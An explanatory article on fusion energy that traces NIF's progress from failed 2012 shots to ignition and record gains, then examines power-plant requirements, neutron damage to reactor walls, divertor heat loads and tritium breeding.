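John Nuckolls and three colleagues at Livermore published the basic scheme in 1972. They calculated that about a kilojoule of laser light might be enough to break even and that a megajoule could give a high gain. Livermore's Shiva laser delivered ten kilojoules in 1977, but its implosions performed poorly. The laboratory found that Shiva's infrared light was producing the energetic electrons that heat fuel too early, so it equipped its next large laser, Nova, to convert some of its light to ultraviolet. Nova delivered up to 40 kilojoules of ultraviolet light and did not break even either. The first shot to break even used 2.05 megajoules, about two thousand times the kilojoule estimated in 1972.

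In the late 1970s and the 1980s, Livermore and Los Alamos ran the Halite and Centurion experiments, in which X-rays from underground nuclear explosions in Nevada imploded small capsules of fusion fuel. Most of the results are still secret, but the US government has stated that they settled the basic question of whether high gain was feasible. The experiments were a much closer existence proof for NIF than a star or a hydrogen bomb, because their capsules worked on the same principle as NIF's. But a bomb supplies far more X-rays than any laser can, so the tests did not establish how little energy would be enough or whether lasers could deliver it evenly. Planners then proposed a laser of 5 to 10 megajoules. A National Academies review in 1990 considered that too large a step, and the government settled on a design of 1.8 megajoules, which left less room for error.

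NIF opened in 2009, and its first campaign had until September 2012 to achieve ignition. Simulations had predicted yields above 10 megajoules, but the campaign fell short by a factor of thousands. A shot in March 2012 produced 4.2 × 10¹⁴ neutrons, equivalent to about 1.2 kilojoules of fusion energy.

Daniel Clark and colleagues later worked out why by simulating the March 2012 shot repeatedly, adding its known flaws one at a time. *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023) reproduces this work.

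| Version of the March 2012 shot | Neutrons | Shortfall from a perfect implosion |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, no flaws | 3.3 × 10¹⁶ | None |
| Simulation, uneven X-rays only | 3.9 × 10¹⁵ | 8 times |
| Simulation, supporting film only | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ | 15 times |
| Simulation, all flaws, two dimensions | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 30 times |
| Simulation, all flaws, three dimensions | 6.0 × 10¹⁴ | 50 times |
| Experiment | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | 80 times |

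The worst flaw was the "tent", a pair of very thin plastic films that hold the capsule in the middle of the hohlraum. The films started a ripple where they touched the capsule, and the ripple grew until fingers of cold fuel reached deep into the hot spot.

The code's equations were therefore roughly adequate, given the right flaws and enough computing power to follow them in three dimensions. But Clark's team published this analysis in 2016, and explaining a result is easier than predicting it. To predict this one, a designer would have had to suspect before the campaign that the film mattered as much as the evenness of the X-rays. According to Abu-Shawareb, the team identified the film's effect between 2013 and 2016, after years of disappointing shots.

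### The changes that led to ignition

Reshaping the laser pulse brought the first large improvement. The new pulse produced a stronger early shock, which left the fuel warmer and harder to compress but slowed the growth of ripples on the capsule. In 2013 this change raised the yield about tenfold, to a target gain of 0.015.

From 2014 the team put less gas in the hohlraum, which almost eliminated one type of scattered light and the energetic electrons that came with it. The capsule absorbed 15 percent more energy as a result. Diamond capsules replaced plastic ones around the same time. Because diamond is denser, the implosion took 7 to 8 billionths of a second instead of 12 to 16, and the hohlraum wall had less time to expand into the path of the beams. By 2017 the gain was 0.03. The team then made the capsule 10 to 20 percent wider and controlled its shape by transferring energy between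 the beams, which brought the gain to 0.09 in February 2021.

The next jump in gain, to 0.7, took only six months. The team narrowed the capsule's glass fill tube from 5 micrometres to 2, used capsules with far fewer pits, and moved three windows in the hohlraum that had been pushing the implosion off centre. They also shrank the laser entrance holes from 3.65 to 3.1 millimetres in diameter, which cut the area through which X-rays escaped by 28 percent. On 8 August 2021 a shot released 1.35 megajoules. The fuel had ignited by Lawson's standard, though not by the official definition, which requires a gain above 1.

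The team then tried to repeat the August shot and could not. Kritcher, Zylstra and colleagues (2024) report in *Design of the first fusion experiment to achieve target energy gain G* that the follow-up shots reached only 30 to 50 percent of the August yield, because of worse capsules and slight imbalances in the laser or the target. The design was so close to the threshold that small flaws decided whether the burn became self-sustaining.

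Kritcher's group responded by adding margin to the design. Engineers had found ways to protect the final optics from debris, so NIF's laser could deliver 2.05 megajoules instead of about 1.9. The designers used the extra energy to drive a diamond shell about 7 percent thicker, which holds the fuel together longer and resists mixing better. The first test, in September 2022, produced a hot spot flattened by about 12 micrometres but still released 1.2 megajoules. Kritcher and colleagues estimate that the 2021 design would have released less than 0.28 megajoules with the same distortion. On 5 December they fired the new design again, changing only the settings that controlled the hot spot's shape, and it released 3.15 megajoules.

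The fraction of the fuel that burned in December 2022 was 4.3 percent, compared with 1.8 percent in August 2021. Abu-Shawareb compares these figures with a simple scaling rule, in which the burned fraction is proportional to areal density and, at these temperatures, to about the 1.8 power of temperature. The December fuel had 15 percent more areal density and was 35 percent hotter, so the rule gives

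1.15 × 1.35^1.8 ≈ 2.0,

close to the measured ratio. Much of the extra temperature came from fusion itself. This feedback is how an 8 percent increase in laser energy, with a thicker shell and a rounder implosion, more than doubled the yield.

Later shots changed the capsule further.

| Date | Laser energy (megajoules) | Fusion energy (megajoules) | Target gain | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
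| August 2021 | 1.89 | 1.35 | 0.7 | Better hohlraum and capsule |
| September 2022 | 2.05 | 1.2 | 0.6 | Thicker capsule, more laser energy |
| December 2022 | 2.05 | 3.15 | 1.5 | Rounder implosion |
| July 2023 | 2.05 | 3.88 | 1.9 | Cleaner diamond |
| October 2023 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 1.5 | More laser energy |
| February 2024 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 2.4 | Further shots at this energy |
| February 2025 | 2.05 | 5.0 | 2.4 | Gradual tungsten doping |
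| April 2025 | 2.08 | 8.6 | 4.1 | Same design, better capsule and laser delivery |

The December 2022 capsule had more than 400 specks of tungsten compound in its wall, and the cleaner capsule of July 2023 yielded more fusion energy at the same laser energy. Designers deliberately add a layer of tungsten to the capsules to block high-energy X-rays that would heat the fuel too soon. In earlier capsules this layer had sharp edges, and simulations indicated that the edges triggered mixing. In the 2025 capsules, the tungsten concentration rose and fell smoothly over 6 micrometres.

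AIP's *A look back at over a decade of inertial confinement fusion experiments* (2026), which summarises a review by John Lindl and other NIF scientists, names better capsules and the increase in laser energy from 1.9 to 2.2 megajoules as central to the rise in yields. Since 2022, the capsules seem to have mattered more. *NIF achieves record laser energy* (2023) reported that the first ignition shot at 2.2 megajoules released less energy than the July 2023 shot, which used 2.05 megajoules. The shot with the record yield used only 2.08 megajoules.

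NIF's yield varies from shot to shot, and its best result is not typical. Shots in February and April 2025 used the same design, but the April shot released 70 percent more energy. A shot in June 2025 with a modified hohlraum released 2.4 megajoules. Another, on 1 October, released 3.6 megajoules and exposed weapons-grade plutonium to its neutrons to test how warhead materials would survive a nuclear encounter. Vincent Tang, who heads the laboratory's laser directorate, said that ignition shots "are never going to be easy" (Evangelista, 2026, *NIF and JLF User Groups Celebrate Milestones and New Capabilities*).

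### How well can simulations predict a shot now?

The simulations behind the December 2022 shot were much better than those of 2012, but they still relied heavily on experiments. Kritcher and colleagues adjusted the laser power in their code until the simulated implosion matched the shape and speed measured in separate test shots. They also used measurements to choose the difference in wavelength between the beams, because they could not model late-time drive symmetry accurately enough. With these adjustments, the code predicted that making the September implosion rounder would more than double its yield. The December yield was about 2.6 times as high.

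Real implosions have also come closer to ideal ones. The March 2012 shot fell short of a perfect implosion by a factor of 80. For the December 2022 shot, Kritcher and colleagues estimate that lopsidedness reduced performance by a factor of 4.5, and roughness on the diamond and ice reduced it by 32 percent.

Kustowski and colleagues, a different group at Livermore, forecast the probability of success. They ran about 30,000 simulations with varying amounts of asymmetry, mixing and other flaws, and trained a neural network to imitate the results. The statistics required about a million evaluations, which would have taken too long with direct simulation. They then inferred the flaws in the August 2021 shot and its repeats from the measurements of each, which gave them a range of flaws to expect in future shots. To apply this to the new design, they retrained the network on a few dozen new simulations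 and calculated how often the design would ignite.

The laboratory's leaders saw the forecast a few days before the shot. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition* puts the chance of a gain above 1 at 50.2 percent, compared with 17.3 percent for the August 2021 design. Kustowski and colleagues give 48 and 7 percent for the same designs. But *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports a probability above 70 percent, which Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* gives as 74 percent. Spears and colleagues also present their figure as a forecast from before the shot, so the accounts conflict.

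The shot alone cannot show which number was right, because success is only about one and a half times as likely under a 74 percent forecast as under a 50 percent one. Later shots are better evidence, and Kustowski and colleagues found that several with the same laser energy agreed with the model's predictions. On any of these figures, the new design had much better odds than the old one, and the team knew this before firing.

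The forecast was possible only because the failed repeats of 2021 let physicists measure how much the flaws varied from shot to shot. NIF carries out only about ten full-scale experiments with D-T fuel a year, so such data are scarce. Physicists chose the thicker capsule using conventional simulations, and the forecasting model only estimated how well it would tolerate flaws.

### Optic damage and the planned upgrade

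Running the laser at higher energy has worn it out faster. NIF's director reported in February 2026 that debris was damaging the final optics in ways the operators had not seen before (Brunton, 2026, *National Ignition Facility Update*). He blamed delays in refurbishment funding. The laboratory had lowered the maximum energy from 2.2 to 1.9 megajoules as a precaution and was repairing the 32 worst-affected beamlines. Brunton planned to run at 2.05 megajoules from the summer of 2026 and to decide in the following financial year whether to return to 2.2.

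Ignition is still possible under the lower limit. *First Demonstration of Improved Fusion Yield with Increased Compression through Reduced Adiabat* (2025) describes a version of the August 2021 design with slightly different shock timing, which keeps the fuel cooler so that it compresses more. This version released up to 80 percent more energy than the original from about 1.9 megajoules of laser light, and the results were repeatable. Earlier attempts at higher compression had failed because they made the implosion less stable.

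In April 2026 the US government approved the conceptual design of an upgrade that will raise the laser's energy from 2.2 to 2.6 megajoules (NNSA, 2026). In its announcement, NNSA, the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons, justified the upgrade entirely by weapons work. The extra energy will come from laser glass added to slots the original builders left empty. Brunton expects yields above 30 megajoules, a gain of about 12, and a start in 2032 if the funding arrives.

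### Where the energy goes

Abu-Shawareb writes that NIF typically consumes about 100 times as much energy as the laser delivers, which comes to roughly 205 megajoules for the December 2022 shot. News reports at the time usually gave 300 megajoules. The table uses the lower figure, and its figures for losses inside the hohlraum come from simulations by Kritcher and colleagues.

| Stage of the December 2022 shot | Energy (megajoules) |
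|---|---|
| Electricity drawn | About 205 |
| Infrared laser light | About 4 |
| Ultraviolet light entering the hohlraum | 2.05 |
| X-rays absorbed by the capsule | About 0.3 |
| Work done on the fuel | 0.02 |
| Part of that work that heats the hot spot | 0.008 |
| Fusion energy released | 3.15 |

More than half of the energy in the ultraviolet light went into heating the hohlraum's wall, and a quarter escaped through the entrance holes as X-rays. Material blasted off the capsule's surface carried away most of the energy the capsule absorbed. The fuel released more than 150 times the work done on it, but only 1.5 percent of the electricity drawn. This percentage, called the wall-plug gain, falls to about 1 percent if the electricity drawn was 300 megajoules, a higher estimate. For the record shot of April 2025, the wall-plug gain was about 4 percent, or 3 percent on the higher estimate.

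If NIF repeated its record once a day, the average fusion power would be

8,600,000 joules / 86,400 seconds ≈ 100 watts,

about as much as an old-fashioned light bulb uses. The laser would draw an average of at least 2,400 watts to produce it.

These figures are weak evidence against laser fusion in general. NIF's builders chose its laser and targets to give the best chance of ignition and made no attempt to save electricity. Flashlamps power its laser glass and waste most of their light, whereas newer lasers use efficient diodes. But replacing the laser would not be enough. If all 0.22 milligrams of fuel in the December 2022 capsule had fused, it would have released about 74 megajoules, a target gain of 36. With a 40 percent efficient turbine, NIF's present laser would need a gain of about 250 to break even on electricity, so even a complete burn would not have produced net electricity from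 that shot.

### What a laser power plant would need

A plant with a 10 percent efficient laser and a 40 percent efficient turbine breaks even on electricity at a gain of about 25, by the earlier formula for engineering gain. At a gain of 100 it sends a quarter of its output back to the laser and can sell the rest. The energies below assume 2 megajoules of light per shot.

| Per shot, in megajoules | NIF's record shot with a 40 percent turbine | Plant at break-even | Plant at a gain of 100 |
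|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity to the laser | 208 | 20 | 20 |
| Light on the target | 2.08 | 2 | 2 |
| Fusion energy | 8.6 | 50 | 200 |
| Electricity generated | 3.4 | 20 | 80 |
| Electricity left to sell | None (205 short) | 0 | 60 |

NIF's gain therefore has to rise about 24-fold from its record. Burning more of the fuel could provide part of that increase, since the April 2025 shot burned just under 12 percent of its fuel. But a gain of 100 from 2 megajoules of laser energy requires burning about 0.6 milligrams of fuel, nearly three times as much as the December 2022 capsule contained. Even if 30 percent of the fuel burned, the capsule would have to hold about 2 milligrams. The same laser energy would have to compress nine times as much fuel as in 2022, so a plant needs to drive the implosion more efficiently as well as burn a larger share of the fuel.

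Sixty megajoules is about 17 kilowatt-hours, so to send 600 megawatts to the grid, the plant would have to fire ten times a second, or 864,000 times a day. NIF fires about once a day. *Optics for Laser Driven Nuclear Fusion*, a white paper from the laser optics maker Optoman, cites European plans that also call for ten shots a second and a laser efficiency above 10 percent. Although NIF's staff can inspect and replace damaged optics between shots, debris still forced them to reduce the laser's energy. In a day, a plant's optics would go through as many shots as NIF's would in more than two thousand years.

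Each shot also destroys its target. If electricity sells for 5 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity from each shot would bring in about 83 cents, which would also have to pay for the laser, the building and the staff. If a quarter of that income went to targets, each could cost about 20 cents. At that price, a factory would have to make more than 300 million targets a year, each with a capsule containing an even layer of frozen fuel and, if the plant used X-rays, a hohlraum. The plant would have to inject each target into the chamber and hit it accurately with every beam.

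NIF's experience shows why the cheap targets a power plant needs are hard to make. Microscopic pits and specks of tungsten have changed its yields severalfold, even though specialists make and inspect each capsule individually. Designs that ignite more easily would help because they tolerate more flaws. In simulations by Kritcher and colleagues, still thicker capsules driven by 2.2 megajoules lost less of their yield to roughness and asymmetry. In October 2023, Livermore began a three-year project on power-plant targets, partly to work out how much variation between targets a plant could accept. At a gain of 100, each shot would also send about 160 megajoules of neutrons into the chamber walls, which would have to survive ten such bursts a second.

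## Reactor walls and tritium: problems that a burning plasma does not solve

In a plant that burns D-T fuel, whether it uses magnets or lasers, neutrons carry four fifths of the fusion energy into the surrounding structure. They damage the walls, but the plant needs them to make more tritium. In a magnetic plant, much of the remaining energy flows toward a narrow strip of wall. A better plasma does not solve these problems, and a more powerful one increases both the neutron damage and the heat on the wall.

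### What a 14.1 MeV neutron does to metal

When a neutron bounces off a nucleus A times its own mass, it can pass on at most a fraction 4A/(A + 1)² of its energy. For iron, A is 56, so a 14.1 MeV neutron can give an iron atom nearly 1 MeV. Knocking an atom out of its place in the crystal takes only about 40 electronvolts. The struck atom therefore dislodges many of its neighbours, which dislodge others. The usual estimate of the total is

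N = 0.8E / 2D,

where E is the energy that goes into these collisions and D is the 40 electronvolts. An atom that spends 100,000 electronvolts in this way causes about 1,000 displacements. Most of the displaced atoms drop into an empty site within trillionths of a second. The rest stay wedged between other atoms and leave vacancies behind.

Engineers measure the neutron dose in displacements per atom (dpa), the average number of times each atom has been knocked out of its place. Ibarra and Hasegawa (2025), in *Overview of IFMIF/EVEDA project and DONES Programme*, expect 20 dpa per year of full power in DEMO, a planned demonstration power plant, but only about 1 dpa over ITER's whole life. Królas (2024) gives 20 to 50 dpa as DEMO's lifetime dose. This fits the annual figure only if it refers to parts that the operators replace, since a wall that can take 50 dpa would last two and a half years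 at full power.

Metal bends because layers of atoms can slip past one another. Radiation defects obstruct this slipping, which makes steel harder but more likely to crack. They also raise the temperature below which steel snaps instead of bending. Vacancies can drift together into voids, which make the steel swell, and a few percent of swelling would distort parts that must fit within millimetres.

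Fast neutrons also break up some nuclei and leave helium inside the metal. Ibarra, Królas and colleagues (2025), in *DONES performance, experimental capabilities and perspectives*, estimate that DEMO's steel will gain 11 to 14 helium atoms per million for each dpa. At that rate, the steel would hold 550 to 700 per million after 50 dpa. Because helium does not dissolve in steel, it collects in vacancies, where it helps voids to grow, and along the boundaries between crystals, where its bubbles can make the steel split.

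Other reactions make the metal radioactive. Steelmakers can limit this by leaving out elements that would stay radioactive for a long time, such as niobium and molybdenum. EUROFER, the steel Europe intends for DEMO, uses tungsten and tantalum instead. Even so, robots will have to do all the maintenance near the plasma. Neutrons also turn some tungsten atoms into rhenium and osmium, which make the already brittle metal more brittle.

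Candidate steels have survived large doses in fission reactors. The American steel HT9 reached about 200 dpa in a fast reactor, and EUROFER about 70 dpa in Russia's BOR-60. The EUROFER samples hardened, and the temperature at which they turned brittle rose by around 200 degrees, although the hardening levelled off at high doses. But fission neutrons average about 2 MeV, and the reactions that make helium in iron need several MeV. Steel in a fast reactor therefore typically gains less than one helium atom per million atoms for each dpa, under a tenth of the rate in a fusion plant. These tests show that the steels can tolerate displacement, but provide little evidence of how they would withstand displacement and helium together.

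### IFMIF-DONES and the time a test takes

IFMIF-DONES, a facility under construction at Escúzar in southern Spain, should supply neutrons much like those in a fusion plant. An accelerator will fire deuterium nuclei at 40 MeV into a 25-millimetre-thick curtain of liquid lithium flowing at 15 metres per second. The collisions will release neutrons with a broad peak around 14 to 16 MeV. Steel samples will sit directly behind the curtain.

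With the beam focused on a small area, Ibarra and colleagues calculate a damage rate of a little over 23 dpa per year of continuous running, in a volume of a tenth of a litre. They expect the facility to run 70 percent of the time, so a sample reaches 50 dpa in

50 / (23 × 0.7) ≈ 3.1 years.

The test facility would damage samples hardly faster than DEMO itself. A permanent wall lasting 30 years at full power would receive 600 displacements per atom. Testing one sample to that dose would take 37 years, longer than the facility's planned life, so designers must assume that walls will be replaceable.

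There are quicker tests, but they all distort the result.

| Test | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|
| Fission reactor | Too little helium in most candidate steels |
| Fission reactor, steel with added boron or nickel | More helium, but the additives change the steel |
| Spallation source (protons smashing heavy nuclei) | Too much helium |
| Beams of iron, helium and hydrogen ions | Damage only in a very thin layer, and far too fast |
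| Protons at 20 to 30 MeV | Right amount of helium, but still only a thin layer |

Ion beams tempt researchers most because they damage materials quickly. At a typical rate of 0.001 displacements per atom (dpa) per second, a beam delivers 50 dpa in 14 hours, about 1,600 times as fast as a fusion plant would. But defects need time to move, meet and cancel out, so steel damaged in hours does not end up in the same state as steel damaged over years. Ibarra and colleagues would use ion and proton beams to choose which materials are worth testing with neutrons, and this seems the right use for these beams.

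DONES has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Narrowing the beam raises the dose in the foremost positions to 30 or 40 displacements per atom a year, but leaves room for fewer samples. At a beam energy of 35 MeV, the ratio of helium to displacements is closer to that in a water-cooled DEMO design, but the damage builds up more slowly. Tungsten in the most intense region would produce four to five times too much gas.

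Physicists proposed sources of this type in the early 1980s, and an international team drew up the first IFMIF design in the 1990s. The source needs no burning plasma, so governments could have started on it long before ITER. The accelerator is difficult, though. According to Ibarra and Hasegawa, a prototype in Japan reached nearly the full current at 5 MeV in 2024, with the beam on 8.75 percent of the time for about a minute. It could not run longer because the parts that feed radio power into it overheated. DONES needs a continuous beam at eight times the prototype's energy.

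Ibarra and colleagues scheduled work on the main IFMIF-DONES building to start in 2025, with full power in 2034 and a first set of irradiated samples before 2040. Granada es Noticia's *Arrancan en Escúzar las obras del edificio que albergará el acelerador* reported that in September 2026 builders were still preparing the ground and were due to start on the structure about two months later. The European Union is paying €202 million, roughly a quarter of the cost, according to Foro Nuclear's *The EU invests €202 million in the IFMIF-DONES accelerator in Granada, Spain* (2025). Better models could reduce the number of samples needed, but each sample still has to receive its full radiation dose, and any estimate of how much fusion could be sped up by faster thinking has to account for that time.

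### Heat on the divertor

A magnetic plant also has to remove the heat that stays in the plasma. In ITER, helium nuclei should supply 100 megawatts of heat and external heaters another 50. Some of this leaves as radiation, and about 87 megawatts crosses the plasma's edge. Spread evenly over about 700 square metres of wall, that would be 0.12 megawatts per square metre, less than twice the heat per unit area from a kitchen hotplate.

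It does not spread evenly. Once outside the plasma's edge, charged particles stream along the magnetic field in a thin layer to plates in the divertor, the exhaust chamber. In 2013 Thomas Eich and colleagues fitted measurements from several tokamaks with a formula that implies a layer only about 1 millimetre thick in ITER. Spreading field lines and tilted plates might widen the strip they heat to about 2.5 centimetres. With two strips, each about 36 metres long, the load is

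87 / (2 × 36 × 0.025) ≈ 48 megawatts per square metre.

The Sun's surface radiates 63. Water-cooled tungsten plates can take about 10 continuously and 20 for short periods.

Operators therefore have to disperse about four fifths of this heat before it reaches the plates. They inject a gas such as neon or nitrogen nearby, and the gas radiates the energy in all directions. Too much gas cools the main plasma or dilutes its fuel. The problem may be milder than the formula suggests, since simulations by Choong-Seock Chang and colleagues in 2017 gave a layer nearly 6 millimetres thick for ITER. The formula and the simulations agree for existing tokamaks, so only experiments on a larger machine can determine which is right.

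A power plant will be harder still. A plant producing 2,000 megawatts of fusion power would have four times ITER's helium heating, in a ring perhaps one and a half times as large. It would also have to run for years while neutrons damaged the copper alloy that carries heat away from the plates.

Most designers choose tungsten for the surface because it has a high melting point, about 3,400 degrees Celsius, and plasma erodes it slowly. But tungsten atoms keep many of their electrons even in a hot plasma, so they radiate strongly, and a few per hundred thousand fuel nuclei can cool the core badly. Heat and helium can also crack or roughen the surface, and a tungsten plate cannot repair itself.

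A film of liquid lithium can renew itself, because fresh metal flows in. Lithium atoms have only three electrons, so a plasma can tolerate far more lithium than tungsten. The film also absorbs hydrogen that would otherwise return to the plasma cold, and lithium coatings have improved confinement in several tokamaks. But lithium evaporates quickly above roughly 450°C, which limits how hot the surface can run. It also burns in air and reacts violently with water. Because it conducts electricity, moving it through a strong magnetic field takes force. It absorbs tritium as readily as ordinary hydrogen, so a plant would have to keep extracting tritium from the lithium to use as fuel. Tungsten is the safer choice for the next machines, but nobody has shown that either surface can last for years in a power plant.

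### How much tritium a plant needs

Each D-T reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases 17.6 MeV. Producing a gigawatt of fusion power for a year, or 3.16 × 10¹⁶ joules, therefore takes about 1.12 × 10²⁸ reactions and 56 kilograms of tritium. The world's civil tritium stock is around 25 kilograms, mostly a by-product of Canadian fission reactors that use heavy water. Tritium has a half-life of 12.3 years, so the stock loses about 1.4 kilograms a year to decay.

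Buying the fuel is hopeless. At about $30,000 a gram, 56 kilograms would cost $1.7 billion. The same gigawatt-year would yield some 3.5 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity at 40 percent efficiency, worth about $175 million at 5 cents each. So a plant has to make its own tritium by surrounding the plasma with a "blanket" that contains lithium. Two reactions are useful:

⁶Li + neutron → helium + tritium + 4.8 MeV

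⁷Li + neutron → helium + tritium + neutron − 2.5 MeV

The reaction with lithium-6 works with neutrons of any speed and adds about a quarter to the plant's energy. The reaction with lithium-7, which makes up more than 92 percent of natural lithium, needs a fast neutron but releases a slower one that can make more tritium.

### The neutron budget

A D-T reaction releases only one neutron, and that neutron has to produce a replacement for the tritium nucleus the reaction burned. With lithium-6 alone, any lost neutron leaves the plant short of fuel. Blankets therefore usually include beryllium or lead, whose nuclei can release two neutrons when a fast neutron strikes them. The table gives a neutron budget in round numbers. It assumes that 15 percent of the neutrons miss the blanket because heaters, instruments and the divertor take up part of the wall, and that steel and other structure absorb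 10 percent of the neutrons inside the blanket.

| Per 100 fusion reactions | Lithium-6 only | With beryllium or lead |
|---|---|---|
| Tritium nuclei burned | 100 | 100 |
| Neutrons released | 100 | 100 |
| Neutrons that enter the blanket | 85 | 85 |
| Neutrons after multiplication by 1.5 | 85 | 128 |
| Tritium nuclei made | 77 | 115 |
| Tritium breeding ratio | 0.77 | 1.15 |

If openings took up 25 percent of the wall, the second ratio would fall to 1.01. Thicker steel would also lower it, so the need to breed enough tritium limits how strong engineers can make the wall. Some studies try to ease this conflict by changing the structure. *Yinsen* (2026), a design for a tokamak to power ships and remote sites, uses a vanadium alloy that absorbs few neutrons, and calculates a ratio of about 1.1. Its molten salt contains beryllium, which multiplies neutrons, so the design needs no separate layer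 to do this. *Deuterium-Tritium Levitated Dipole Fusion Power Plants* (2026), a study of a machine with a magnet floating inside the plasma, assumes a ratio of 1.1 and leaves detailed blanket design for later.

A tritium breeding ratio of exactly 1 would not be enough. According to Khater (2024), of the Livermore laboratory, the surplus has to cover radioactive decay, tritium stuck in the structure, and a reserve in case the processing system fails. New plants also need a starting stock.

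### Abdou's analysis of the fuel cycle

The standard analysis is *Physics and technology considerations for the deuterium–tritium fuel cycle* (Abdou, Riva and colleagues, 2021). It models how much tritium each part of a plant holds over time, and concludes that current physics and technology would not let DEMO or later plants supply themselves with tritium.

Much depends on how little of the tritium burns on each pass through the plasma. A plant with 3 gigawatts of fusion power burns 168 kilograms a year, or 460 grams a day. If 2 percent of the injected tritium burns, operators must inject

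0.46 / 0.02 = 23 kilograms a day,

and recover nearly all of it from the exhaust. When cleaning the exhaust takes four hours, almost 4 kilograms are in the cleaning system at any moment. A reserve large enough to cover a one-day breakdown would need about 23 kilograms, nearly the whole civil stock. This is why Abdou and colleagues reject even a 24-hour reserve as impractical and ask instead for systems that engineers can repair within hours.

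In one analysis, such a plant would need about 11 kilograms of tritium to start, and the world's present supply could start two. If 5 percent of the tritium burned on each pass and processing took one hour, the starting stock would fall below 5 kilograms. Reasonable confidence in self-sufficiency, by the same analysis, requires burning more than 2 percent per pass and a processing time of one to four hours. ITER would burn only an estimated 0.36 percent with an even mix of deuterium and tritium in all the injected gas and pellets. Reserving tritium for pellets fired deep into the plasma, and using deuterium alone near the edge, might raise this to between 1.8 and 3.6 percent. No existing tokamak can reproduce the conditions needed to check those figures.

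In the model, the required breeding ratio also rises when the plant runs less often. A plant that runs half the time burns 84 kilograms of tritium a year. If it must also save 11 kilograms over five years to start a second plant, it needs an extra 2.2 kilograms a year, plus about 0.9 to replace what decays. That total of 3.1 kilograms requires a breeding ratio of at least 1.04, before any other losses. A plant that runs a tenth of the time burns only 17 kilograms a year but still needs the extra 3.1, so the ratio rises to 1.18. Abdou and colleagues find self-sufficiency impossible below 10 percent availability, whatever fraction of the fuel burns. Early plants will probably break down often, so they may run short of fuel while their operators are still learning to keep them running.

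The important factors are broadly the same in later models, but the limits vary in strictness. Thea Energy, an American company designing a stellarator, also places the threshold near 2 percent in *Outlining Tritium Fuel Cycle Design and Modeling* (2025). Meschini, Ferry and colleagues (2023) applied Abdou's approach to compact tokamaks in *Modeling and analysis of the tritium fuel cycle*. They found that burning 0.5 to 1 percent could be enough if the breeding ratio approached 1.2, which would require a better blanket than most designs are expected to provide.

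### What experiments have shown about breeding

No fusion machine has run on tritium it made itself, and experiments so far have tested only parts of the problem. Laboratories have exposed blanket mock-ups to 14 MeV neutrons, but at intensities at least 200,000 times lower than DONES should reach. Another team measured tritium production in a mock-up during JET's second D-T campaign, an experiment cited in *Neutron-source fidelity for laser-driven D--D lithium-blanket tritium-breeding tests* (2026). JET could not have tested a full fuel cycle, because its record shot burned about 0.12 milligrams of tritium and even a perfect blanket would have made hardly more than that.

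The BABY experiments at MIT measure tritium breeding directly in molten salt. *Advancing Tritium Self-Sufficiency in Fusion Power Plants* (2024) describes the first version, which held 100 millilitres. In *BABY 1L*, Delaporte-Mathurin, Goles and colleagues (2025) used a litre of mixed lithium chloride and lithium fluoride, kept at 630 degrees or more. A small D-T neutron source sat below the vessel. Gas carried the tritium out of the salt and through bottles of water, and the team then counted the tritium's radioactive decays.

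The breeding ratio was six times as high as in the first version and agreed closely with computer predictions. It was still far below 1, because most of the neutrons missed the salt or passed through it. The result supports the nuclear calculations used for larger blankets and shows that tritium can be recovered from hot salt. The experiment did not test a blanket under intense radiation, strong magnetic fields and heavy heat loads, conditions in which liquid metals flow differently and solid breeders may crack. Ibarra and colleagues plan to test small blanket sections under more realistic radiation in DONES, and ITER is due to carry test modules.

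One company expects a large tritium surplus from its 333-megawatt FLARE design, a plant that would implode fuel pellets inside a large volume of lithium. NEI Magazine reports that the plant could produce 25 kilograms more tritium a year than it burned. If it ran continuously at 40 percent efficiency, this would require a breeding ratio of about 1.5. Surrounding the fuel with lithium avoids many of a tokamak's neutron losses, but nobody has built the plant or achieved the gain of 1,000 that it needs.

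### Lidsky's case against D-T power

In 1983 Lawrence Lidsky, a nuclear engineer who helped run MIT's fusion centre, argued in *The Trouble with Fusion* that physicists might make D-T fusion work and still produce a reactor nobody would want. He expected it to be larger and more complicated than a fission reactor of the same output, and therefore more expensive and less reliable.

Part of his argument was about heat. A fission reactor divides its fuel among tens of thousands of thin rods, and water flows past all of them, so the core can be small. A fusion plant has to take its energy out through the wall around the plasma, which can withstand only a limited amount of heat. A modern pressurised-water reactor produces around 100 megawatts per cubic metre of core, while ITER's plasma should produce 0.6. The fusion plant also needs a blanket and superconducting magnets around that larger volume.

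Neutrons wear out the reactor wall and make it radioactive, so a leak that a person might have fixed in a day becomes a long job for robots. Lidsky feared that such a plant would spend too much time shut down to pay for itself. In Abdou's model, a plant that is shut down too often also cannot make enough fuel. According to IFP, Robert Hirsch, who had led the American push for tokamaks in the 1970s, concluded in 1985 that their complex geometry was a fatal flaw.

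Some designers responded by making the reactor smaller. In the 1980s a group at Los Alamos designed a compact pinch reactor with a neutron load of about 20 megawatts per square metre on its wall, more than five times that of a leading tokamak design. Its operators would have replaced the whole core about once a year instead of repairing it piece by piece. MIT's 2015 design for ARC used stronger magnets to shrink the tokamak. The magnets had joints that opened so that a crane could lift out the vessel. The blanket was a tank of molten salt, which neutrons cannot crack.

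These designs address the problems of size and repair but concentrate the damage. A load of 1 megawatt per square metre causes about 10 dpa a year in steel. At 20 megawatts per square metre, the wall would reach 50 dpa in three months, so a wall replaced yearly would need a much tougher steel. *Yinsen* instead accepts a low power density to reduce wall damage, and targets ships and remote places where electricity is already expensive. Whether any of these plants would be cheap enough depends on how long the parts last and how quickly robots can change them, and there is no operating D-T plant in which to measure either.

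*On modeling energetic electrons in laser fusion plasmas* (2026) argues for using spare fusion neutrons to breed fuel for fission reactors, and estimates that one fusion plant could supply five or ten fission plants of equal power. The arithmetic is plausible. If each fusion neutron led to 1.5 useful captures, one capture could replace the tritium and the remaining 0.5 could make fissile fuel. Fission releases about 200 MeV per nucleus, so this fuel would yield about 100 MeV per fusion reaction, nearly six times the energy of the fusion reaction itself. But 1.5 is well above the ratios in most tokamak designs, and such a plant would give up much of fusion's advantage over fission in waste and weapons risk.

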